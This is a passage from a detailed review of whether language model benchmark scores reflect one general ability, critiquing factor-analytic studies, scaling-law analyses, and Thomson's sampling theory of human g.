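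They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. From the values of a, they calculated each question's loading on a general factor, λ, and then a statistic called omega:

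ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²))

Omega was 0.998, which they interpret as showing that one factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variance. But the formula assumes what they wanted to test, because its denominator includes only variance from the general factor and variance specific to single questions, and has no term for variance shared by questions on the same subject. With so many questions, omega will be close to 1 almost regardless of the data, and would still be 0.98 if every loading were only 0.3.

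Their other results are more informative. They used principal component analysis to see whether questions in the same subject had similar patterns of right and wrong answers across the 29 models. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the first three components. Random labels would explain about 1.6%, so subject seems to matter, but only slightly.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated each model's ability separately in the four subjects with at least 50 questions. The correlations between these estimates and overall ability ranged from 0.81 (mathematics) to 0.87 (computer science). They call the subject scores nearly redundant, which is too strong, because a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. The overall score also includes the subject's own questions, which raises the correlation, although measurement error in the subject scores lowers it. The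 evidence favours one dominant dimension, but with 29 models it cannot rule out smaller ones.

### What the samples leave out

These methods can only detect abilities on which models differ. If every model fails a test, or every model gets full marks, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tests. Sharma and colleagues had to drop 85 questions that no model answered correctly. In a 2023 paper, Ilić kept only 22 of 60 tests because too many models scored close to chance on the rest. A general factor among the remaining tests therefore does not show whether the abilities measured by the excluded material would rise with the others.

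The tests also cover a narrow range of abilities. Ilić and Gignac did not measure spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, and they acknowledge that their tests may have inflated the general factor by being so similar. Newer batteries add programming and tool use but still consist mostly of text.

The models are also not a random sample. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, 77% of the cells are empty, and popular models have far more scores than the rest. Sharma and colleagues excluded eight of their 37 models because too many answers were missing, and a disproportionate number of those eight were designed for extended reasoning. Epoch AI adds that the range of release dates affects the results. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test.

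## Is there one ability or several?

Researchers have reported one, three and eight factors in the benchmark scores of language models. The studies use different models and benchmarks, but much of the disagreement comes from how many factors researchers keep and whether they let those factors correlate. Even scores used to argue for several abilities can contain a strong shared dimension.

### Three factors and eight factors

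In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large suite of language tests. Many of the models were versions of GPT-3 or its contemporaries, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs better fit against the number of factors. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), and concluded that language models' capabilities "are not monolithic".

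The same data contain a large general dimension, though. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so the first principal component must account for at least about 58% of total variance. The three factors also correlate, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. If one higher factor produced these correlations, comprehension would have a loading of almost exactly 1 on it, reasoning 0.51 and language modelling 0.43. The results are therefore compatible with a general factor that is nearly the same as comprehension. They are also compatible with many other explanations, because with 29 models the correlation of 0.22 could be anything from −0.14 to 0.53.

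The three-factor model also fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where researchers usually want at least 0.95, and 0.26 on RMSEA, a measure of misfit that they usually want at 0.08 or less. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave much the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

The best evidence that the factors are distinct came from instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions. Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (r = 0.44) and lower on language modelling (r = −0.50). This makes sense because tuning pulls a model away from pure next-word prediction. But the factor scores for plain and tuned versions of GPT-3 at four sizes don't show a consistent trade-off. At the three smaller sizes, the tuned version was much worse at language modelling and about equal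 at reasoning. At the largest size, the tuned versions were far better at reasoning and slightly better at language modelling.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They call these factors skills, which include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. When they left out 30% of the models at random, all eight skills reappeared in nearly the same form.

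But some of the skills are hard to interpret. No task has a loading above 0.38 on the skill for social and ethical judgement, so that skill accounts for at most 14% of the variance in any task. Another skill covers both paraphrases of news sentences and questions about legal contracts. Maimon and colleagues suggest that these tasks group together because the models find both easy. If so, the skill partly reflects task difficulty rather than a kind of ability.

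The eight skills also describe new models less well than old ones. Maimon and colleagues fitted the skills to 48 older models, then used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The error was 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the older models. They conclude that the new models differ from the old ones mostly in their levels of the same skills, but an error three or four times as large could also mean that the new models differ in ways the eight skills don't cover.

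### How the method sets the number

In Zhu's scores for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, the number of factors depends on the rule used to choose it. The first two eigenvalues are 9.53 and 0.91, out of a total of 12. The Kaiser rule and parallel analysis both give one factor. Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variance. That requirement alone would give two factors for Zhu's scores. The Bayesian information criterion, which adds factors as long as the fit improves by more than a set penalty, gives four. Zhu notes that when scores correlate this strongly, this criterion keeps factors that account for very little common variance.

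The Kaiser rule also keeps smaller factors when there are more tests. Its cutoff, an eigenvalue of 1, is 8.3% of total variance for Zhu's 12 tests but only 2.3% for Maimon and colleagues' 44.

Maimon and colleagues also assume that the skills are uncorrelated, which almost guarantees that their analysis will hide a general factor. The correlations between tests don't determine a unique set of factors, because a researcher can rotate the factors into a form that is easier to interpret without changing the fit. In the earlier battery of two mathematics tests and two language tests, tests of the same subject correlate at 0.8 and tests of different subjects at 0.5. Before rotation, one factor accounts for 65% of total variance and another for 15%, and all four tests load at 0.81 on the larger one. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each factor accounts for 40%. The mathematics tests now load at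 0.84 on one factor and 0.30 on the other, and these loadings are reversed for the language tests.

Both versions reproduce every correlation exactly. A reader who saw only the rotated version would probably conclude that the battery measures two separate, equally important skills, since the loadings of 0.30 are the only sign of a general factor. Zhu avoided this kind of rotation for that reason. So a finding of eight uncorrelated skills is not evidence against a general factor, because the researchers could have described the same scores using a general factor.

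### Comparing the rival structures

Fitting several structures to the same data and seeing which does best is more informative. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, did this with more than 4,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They used each model's answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and judged each structure partly by how well it predicted held-out answers. The last column below is the probability that a structure gives a correct answer a higher prediction than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

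| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six uncorrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

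The most flexible structure fits the data best but predicts held-out answers poorly, which suggests it fits noise. Six separate factors predict well, because a model's other answers on a benchmark are a good guide to the held-out ones, but they don't explain the correlations between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure and conclude that the general factor is real and stable, but that a single dimension is "untenable" as a full description.

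Both conclusions seem right, but most of the predictive power comes from the general factor. It puts 90% of pairs of answers in the right order on its own, and adding the benchmark factors raises this to 95%, which halves the errors. The benchmark factors also may not correspond to abilities. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so some of what those factors pick up is unrelated to a benchmark's subject.

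Instruction tuning again seems to affect abilities differently. Models with a chat format, a sign of such tuning, scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction following (a coefficient of +1.82) but lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories (−1.03). Across repeated samples of questions, the gain scored 0.99 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1, but the loss scored only 0.47. Hardy and colleagues call this a potential trade-off. Such a trade-off would explain how a strong general factor could exist among today's models even though some training methods help one ability and harm another.

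A model's general factor score also differs from its average score. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1%. About 90% stayed in the top tenth, so the difference matters mainly for choosing between the best models.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers were all building larger versions of similar models, and then fell as their methods diverged. Krakauer bases this on separate analyses of four periods, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (competition math), and HumanEval (programming).

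| Period | Models | First component, share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. But it includes only four models, which is far too few to establish a decline. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, the first eigenvalue exceeded 2.56, which corresponds to a share of 64%, about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen more often. A share of 64% is therefore compatible with either a strong general factor or none.

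Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last period, which would pass the Kaiser rule. This can't be on the usual scale, because the eigenvalues of four tests add up to 4 and the first leaves only 1.44. The corrected value is about 1.41, which is still unremarkable because the scores of four models can produce only three components, whose eigenvalues must average 1.33. Krakauer accepts that the data are too sparse to confirm a second factor.

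In a pooled analysis, Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release. The first component explained more than 90% of the variance throughout and 93% at the end. Krakauer argues that the older models dominate the pool and mask the recent decline. That may be true, but if so, the pooled analysis gives little support for a decline.

The better evidence comes from the two middle periods. With GPQA Diamond included as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between them, which means the average correlation fell from about 0.90 to 0.71. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models. But each period has only seven models, and for a single pair of benchmarks a difference of that size would be smaller than its standard error. Averaging over the ten pairs reduces the error somewhat, but less than averaging over ten independent pairs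 would, because all the pairs involve the same models.

A general factor can also shrink because the models in the sample become more alike. Suppose again that four tests all correlate at 0.6, and we drop the half of the models with the lowest average scores. If the averages follow a bell curve, their variance falls to 36% of what it was. Before we standardise the scores again, the first eigenvalue falls from 2.8 to about 1.0 and the other three stay at 0.4. The first component's share of the total variance drops from 70% to 46%, although the abilities and the tests have not changed.

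Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, found this pattern in real leaderboards. Wang measures "effective dimensionality" by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if one component holds all the variance, and equals the number of tests if the components hold equal amounts. It was 2.11 for 295 models on 12 benchmarks, but 4.80 for the better half of those models. The general factor therefore separates leading models less, which matters to anyone choosing between them. Discarding weaker models would raise the figure anyway, so the increase doesn't show that abilities become less correlated as models improve. The figure also isn't a count of abilities, since it is 1.92 for the four tests that share one factor and 1.87 for the battery with separate mathematics and language factors.

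A wide range of release dates inflates the correlations between benchmarks, so Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each of the five benchmarks. The trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores. After its removal, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Models that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others, so progress over time accounts for only part of the general factor.

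Zhu made a similar adjustment, with a less certain result. In a three-factor model, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for the change ranges from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so even with 96 configurations it is unclear how much of the factor is due to release dates.

### What is left without the general factor

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks and examined the remaining correlations. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and Krakauer calls them a reasoning cluster. GSM8K and HumanEval, which correlated at 0.53, form an execution cluster, since both require following a procedure step by step. MMLU belonged to neither. Correlations between the clusters were negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer infers that once the general factor is removed, there is a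 trade-off between one kind of ability and another.

The negative correlations don't support that inference. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing that component is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

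The clusters could still be real. Removing only the time trend does not force any correlations to be negative, and when Krakauer did this, the strongest correlations were again between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.90) and between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.86). The weakest was between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (0.47). But other studies divide the benchmarks differently. In Wang's analysis of the better models, GSM8K and MATH fall on the same side, opposite knowledge tests such as MMLU. Zhu's three factors look like practical work with tools, academic knowledge, and hard physics problems. These studies agree much more on the general factor than on the additional factors.

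### How one factor and several can both be right

Zhu also tested whether extra factors improve predictions. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate economically useful work, such as professional assignments, command-line tasks, and banking procedures. Zhu decided in advance to set the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only one, so these four do not form a factor of their own. When Zhu adjusted for release date and extracted three factors, all four benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one.

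For the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated the models' scores on it from the other eleven. The average of the eleven predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. This gain is small, but it removes about a sixth of the error. The three factors also reduced the error for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information is not specific to economic work.

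These results are consistent because the two tests have different thresholds. Parallel analysis would have kept a second factor only if its eigenvalue were above 1.57, and it was 0.91. A factor can fall below that threshold and still be useful for prediction.

Parallel analysis also rejects the second factor in the battery of mathematics and language tests. That result is correct by the method's own rule, but relying on it makes predictions much less accurate than they could be. When we predict one mathematics test from the other three tests, their plain average explains 49% of the variance. The best weighted sum, which gives most of the weight to the other mathematics test, explains 66%.

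However, Zhu's gain depends on the prediction method. It appears with two linear methods, which add up the factors with fixed weights. With two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups, the three factors did worse than the average, raising the mean squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Decision trees need more data to combine several inputs, and 96 configurations may not be enough. General ability also seems to have been spread across all three factors, since the first predicted only 11% of the variance on its own, so the trees had to combine them to recover it.

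The linear methods made better predictions overall, so their result deserves more weight, but it may not mean that there are several abilities. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, and a single factor that weighted the most informative benchmarks more heavily might have achieved some of the same gain.

### Abilities that no test covers

No method can make up for tests missing from a battery. Wang shows this with a geometric model, in which a system's abilities form a shape in many dimensions and each benchmark measures its width in one direction. Two different shapes can have the same width in every measured direction. Adding questions to existing benchmarks makes those measurements more precise but gives no information about the other directions.

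Wang also tries to calculate the size of this blind spot, with less success. For the top half of the models on 12 benchmarks, the formula implies that scores cannot reliably distinguish two models less than 27.6 units apart. But by Wang's measure of the spread, no two models in that sample can be more than 14.6 units apart, so the limit is too loose to be informative. Wang also split the 12 benchmarks randomly into two halves 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two halves had different top models, but the leading models had very similar scores, so noise could have caused many of these differences.

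Regardless of those figures, if the battery of mathematics and language tests had contained only the language tests, a single factor would have explained their correlation perfectly. The scores would have given no sign that mathematics was a partly separate skill, however many language tests the researcher added. Zhu's main analysis has a similar gap. It leaves out the battery's only image benchmark, because including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. The single factor in the remaining 12 benchmarks is therefore no evidence about whether visual ability correlates with the abilities they measure.

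## Why do benchmark scores rise together?

There are at least five possible reasons why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The correlation alone isn't enough to identify the cause, but different evidence would favour each reason.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Models differ in one underlying ability | Models of the same size and age still rank alike on different benchmarks, including unusual ones |
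| Larger models do better at everything | The correlations disappear among models of the same size |
| Newer models do better at everything | The correlations disappear among models released at the same time |
| Models learn from much the same text | Scores are closely linked when models share training data, and the link changes when the data change |
| Developers work on every benchmark at once | Scores rise on the tasks developers train for and not on others |

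Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, newer models are often larger, and larger models may do better because they have more of one underlying ability. In that case, removing the effect of size from the scores would also remove some of the effect of that ability.

### How much does size explain?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as formal logic, sarcasm and film recommendations. The models had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. In a five-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and had the highest loading of any factor on 15 of the 19 subtasks. A curve based on the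 logarithm of parameter count explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on this factor.

Kearns then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size, to each subtask:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(log n − b)))

Here n is the number of parameters, c is the score a model would get by guessing, b sets the size at which scores start to climb, and a sets how steeply they climb. The formula explained 52% of the variance on a subtask about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on one about working out who is lying. Subtracting the predicted scores from the real ones shows how much better or worse each model did than its size would suggest. These differences still correlated between subtasks at 0.48 on average, which is about as high as the average correlation between human mental tests, and the first eigenvalue fell only from 11.70 to 9.34. Models that did well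 for their size on one subtask therefore usually did well for their size on others.

The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 makes size look less important than it is. Removing size also removes part of each subtask's variance, which raises the correlation between what is left. If size explains a share s of the variance in each of two subtasks that correlate at 0.64, the correlation after removing it is

(0.64 − s) / (1 − s)

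This equals 0.48 when s is about 0.31. Size would then contribute 0.31 of the original 0.64, or nearly half.

The other half need not come from a single ability. Kearns did not adjust for release date or the amount of training text, which also affect performance. Many models on the leaderboard are modified versions of the same base model, so they share its strengths and weaknesses, and Kearns, unlike Ilić and Gignac, did not remove near-duplicates. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base model as a confounder for this reason, since it affects several scores at once and so makes them correlate.

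### Does the general factor disappear?

Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis mistakes size for ability, and proposes a "structured capabilities" model to separate them. In this model, each capability depends partly on size:

capability = w × log n + remainder

The weight w differs between capabilities, and the remainder differs between models. The capabilities determine the scores through an S-shaped curve, with some error specific to each subtask. To fit the statistical model with standard software, Kearns transformed the scores so that the S-shaped curve became a straight line.

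In this model, the three largest capabilities account for 41%, 36% and 14% of common variance, so none dominates. The first covers simple counting and parsing, and appears even in fairly small models. The second covers sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes. The third covers problems with many steps, such as tracking objects as people swap them, and appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that model size had made one factor appear dominant.

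That conclusion doesn't follow. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out of the model, the result was almost the same, with the three largest factors accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore split up because of the transformation, not because the model included size. Size also still explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the three capabilities. This alone would make the two largest correlate at about 0.46, so there could still be a general factor above them.

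Including size improved two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, although the fit became slightly worse. This supports including size, but it does not show that size is the only thing the subtasks have in common.

### Observational scaling laws

Kearns also compared the new model with an earlier method from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Fitting a conventional scaling law requires training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used public benchmark scores for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families, such as Llama 2, which comes in three sizes. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

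Within each family, a model's score on the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute (the number of calculations used to train it):

S = θ log C + ν

S is the component score, C is training compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. Ruan and colleagues infer that families share the same few capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. The lines explained over 90% of the variance within families, but the families averaged fewer than four models each, which makes the fit less impressive. Better evidence is that Ruan and colleagues, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform on tasks that require a model to act as an agent.

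If they are right, scale and shared ability are compatible explanations, because compute is an input to ability. Model families that use compute more efficiently would also do better on many tests than others of the same size, which could explain some of the correlation Kearns found after removing the effect of size.

A later study, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), uses several skills, including mathematics and instruction following. It treats Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version as separate families.

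Kearns criticizes the original method because its first component is again mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns also argues that principal components, unlike factors, include measurement error and the peculiarities of individual tests, which could make them worse at predicting performance on new tests.

To check this, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and used the other 18 to estimate each model's capabilities. Kearns then fit each method to the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask and used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for structured capabilities and 1.47 for observational scaling laws. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The criticism about measurement error is reasonable in principle, but this test doesn't show that it matters much in practice.

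The same test counts against the criticism about size. Predictions from parameter count alone had an average squared error of 3.56 and were the worst of the three on every subtask. A model's other scores therefore contain a lot of information that its size does not.

### What changes as models get newer?

A later release date does not raise a score by itself, so an explanation based on release dates must include what changed between older and newer models. Krakauer and Zhu still found a substantial general factor after adjusting for release date, but they did not show which changes accounted for the part their adjustments removed.

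Benchmark scores can rise together because developers change how they prepare models for tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models trained before or after November 2023. With equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

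In a further experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training only to older models. This raised their scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, roughly recreating the advantage of newer models. At equal compute, this advantage therefore seems to come mostly from developers training newer models on more material that resembles the tests.

Leaked test answers are a less likely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers measured which answer a model gave the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models did much better than older ones on the same questions when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU. This suggests that scores may also rise together because practice at answering multiple-choice questions can help on every benchmark with that format,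 whatever its subject.

Developers have a reason to prepare models this way because customers and the press pay attention to leaderboards. *Leaderboard Incentives* models this as a game and proves that it has no stable outcome under current benchmarks, because at least one developer could always gain by changing its strategy. If everyone's models received the same training before the test, the game would have one stable outcome, which would rank the models by their underlying quality. These results come from a mathematical model, so they don't show how much developers' choices affect the correlations between real benchmark scores.

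### Shared training data

Models may also resemble each other because they learn from similar text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. Losses on any two datasets, x and y, followed a simple curve:

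L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given body of text can reach on each dataset, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size had almost no effect on the curve, nor did replacing the Llama design with Mamba, which processes text very differently. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, but it moves along the same curve.

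Size could produce a general factor when models learn from the same text. More compute then lowers their loss on general text, and their losses on nine tests of common sense and knowledge fall with it, so a single number predicts performance on all the tests. When the training text differs, two models with the same loss on general text can have different strengths, so one number can no longer predict performance on every test.

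However, loss is less closely linked to benchmark scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to correct answers, which can rise before a model starts choosing those answers. One Mamba model's loss on a set of science questions followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. The models they trained themselves also had only about 420 million parameters.

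### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for evidence of developers' choices in the scores themselves. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. This share is smaller than in most earlier studies, perhaps because the benchmarks include video, games and computer use as well as text.

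The second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce. Tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as office work and operating a computer, had positive weights. Two vision tests and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding and agents.

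The pattern could be partly a product of the method. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models. If a Claude model's gaps were filled mostly from other Claude models, the Claude models would look more alike than they are. The choice of benchmarks matters too. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method that rates tasks by how much they require each of 18 abilities, objects that Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

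Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the large first component. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take different work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

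A table of benchmark scores looks much the same whether the tests share one ability or the scores rise together because of spending. Suppose a developer's budget accounts for 60% of the variance in each score, and luck and priorities, which vary independently for each ability, account for the other 40%. Any two scores then correlate at 0.6, and each has a loading of about 0.775 on a single factor. The earlier example, in which four tests shared one ability, gave the same figures, but here the factor measures spending.

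The difference matters for an intelligence explosion. In a deep world, where one ability underlies all the scores, an AI that raised that ability would get better at everything, including building AI. In a contingent world, improvement in one area would help little in others, so the AI would have to work on each one. Epoch AI writes that "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Progress could still be broad and fast if the AI could do all of that work.

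Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, though developers might spend that money even if the training also helped with other tasks. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If models ranked on it much as they do on other benchmarks, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily be sure that no developer had trained for the task.

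### Is next-word prediction the shared ability?

The history of language models offers some support for the deep world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could only play Go. Language models were trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text, with no particular task in mind, and soon outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

But models share this history, and a general factor describes how they differ. Next-word prediction can explain the general factor only if models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at other tasks.

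Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that benchmarks rank models more consistently once every model has had the same preparation. They trained a separate copy of each of 61 open models for each of 24 benchmarks, making 1,464 copies in all. Before this training, two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way, on average. Afterwards they agreed on 88%, and agreement had improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of total variance rose from 70% to 86%.

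Base models that were better at predicting new text before the extra training usually scored higher on benchmarks after it. The rankings by text prediction and by benchmark score agreed on about 89% of pairs of models. The text came from 2025, after the models' release, so they could not have memorised it.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the contingent explanation. If scores correlated only because some developers prepared their models better for every test, giving all models the same preparation should have weakened the correlations. It strengthened them, which suggests that uneven preparation had obscured some of what the models shared.

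The study does not show that the world is deep, though. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rose with training compute. Among the Qwen models, which come from a single developer, that component explained 93% of the variance. We would expect such a high figure if the models differed mainly in scale. Zhang and colleagues did not check how much of the agreement between benchmarks would remain among models with equal compute.

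They also had to train the models separately for each benchmark, so the result shows how well models can learn a task, not whether learning one task improves another. Testing that would require experiments on transfer between tasks. The extra training also changed the rankings, which shows that developers can raise some scores more than others. That should not be possible in a purely deep world. Among these small models, training on general text seems to create broad potential, and later training affects how much of it appears on each benchmark. Later training may matter more in the leading models, whose developers invest heavily in specialised data.

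## Where does the comparison with human g mislead?

Comparing the general factor in AI with human g doesn't explain the AI factor, because psychologists still disagree about what produces g. Of the four main theories, only Spearman's requires a single general ability.

| Theory | Why test scores correlate | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Mental energy (Spearman) | All tests depend on one quantity | Some measurable feature of the mind or brain should match g |
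| Sampling (Thomson) | Tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities | Tests that share more should correlate more |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Correlations should strengthen during childhood |
| Process overlap | Weak attention lowers scores on many different tests | Correlations should be weaker among more able people |

Spearman attributed g to "mental energy". Later researchers proposed more specific candidates, such as processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) accept in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that such features play a major role in intelligence, but point out that psychologists have not agreed that any one of them is the single cause of g.

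### Ten tests and no general ability

Spearman's main evidence was that the columns of his correlation tables were roughly proportional, as they should be if one factor links all the tests. *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) showed that other causes can produce nearly the same pattern.

Thomson used dice to represent independent elements of ability. A test score was the total of the dice that the test used, and two tests correlated if they had some dice in common:

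r = shared dice / √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

Thomson's ten tests used 145 dice, of which 109 belonged to only one test each. The other 36 each counted toward two to five tests, so no die was common to all ten. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor. The expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a set of tests that did share a general factor. He calculated that telling the two sets of tests apart would take more than a thousand test-takers.

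Thomson designed that arrangement by hand, but random overlap also produces a general factor, as the earlier example with four tests showed. Suppose ten tests each draw at random on half of a large pool of independent elements. Any two tests then share about a quarter of the pool, so they correlate at about (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of total variance, and factor analysis attributes 50% to a general factor. Both the correlation and the factor's share are at the top of the usual human range. Yet this example contains no general ability, and only about one element in a thousand appears in all ten tests.

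The general factor still measures something in this example, because the sum of a person's ten scores correlates at about 0.95 with the total of all the elements in their pool. If a single ability had produced the same correlations, the sum would correlate with that ability at about 0.95 too. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that the two models can't be distinguished statistically, though the models imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

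Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's theory assumes the general ability it is supposed to replace, because any element can contribute to any test and so is already a small piece of general ability. This is partly right, because people do differ in the total of their elements. But no single element has a general effect. If there are 1,000 elements and ten tests that each draw on about half of them, an element is one of about 500 contributors to each of about five tests and contributes nothing to the rest. Tredoux also makes what seems to me a stronger objection, that adding up independent elements doesn't explain how a mind coordinates the interdependent steps of a hard problem.

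There is also evidence against sampling. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although the theory suggests they should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards and backwards are similar tasks but correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate strongly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas sampling predicts broader effects. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* adds that traditional sampling models do not explain why tests cluster into broad abilities such as verbal and spatial skill.

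Thomson himself warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. The mathematics, he wrote, left the question open.

### Abilities that help one another grow

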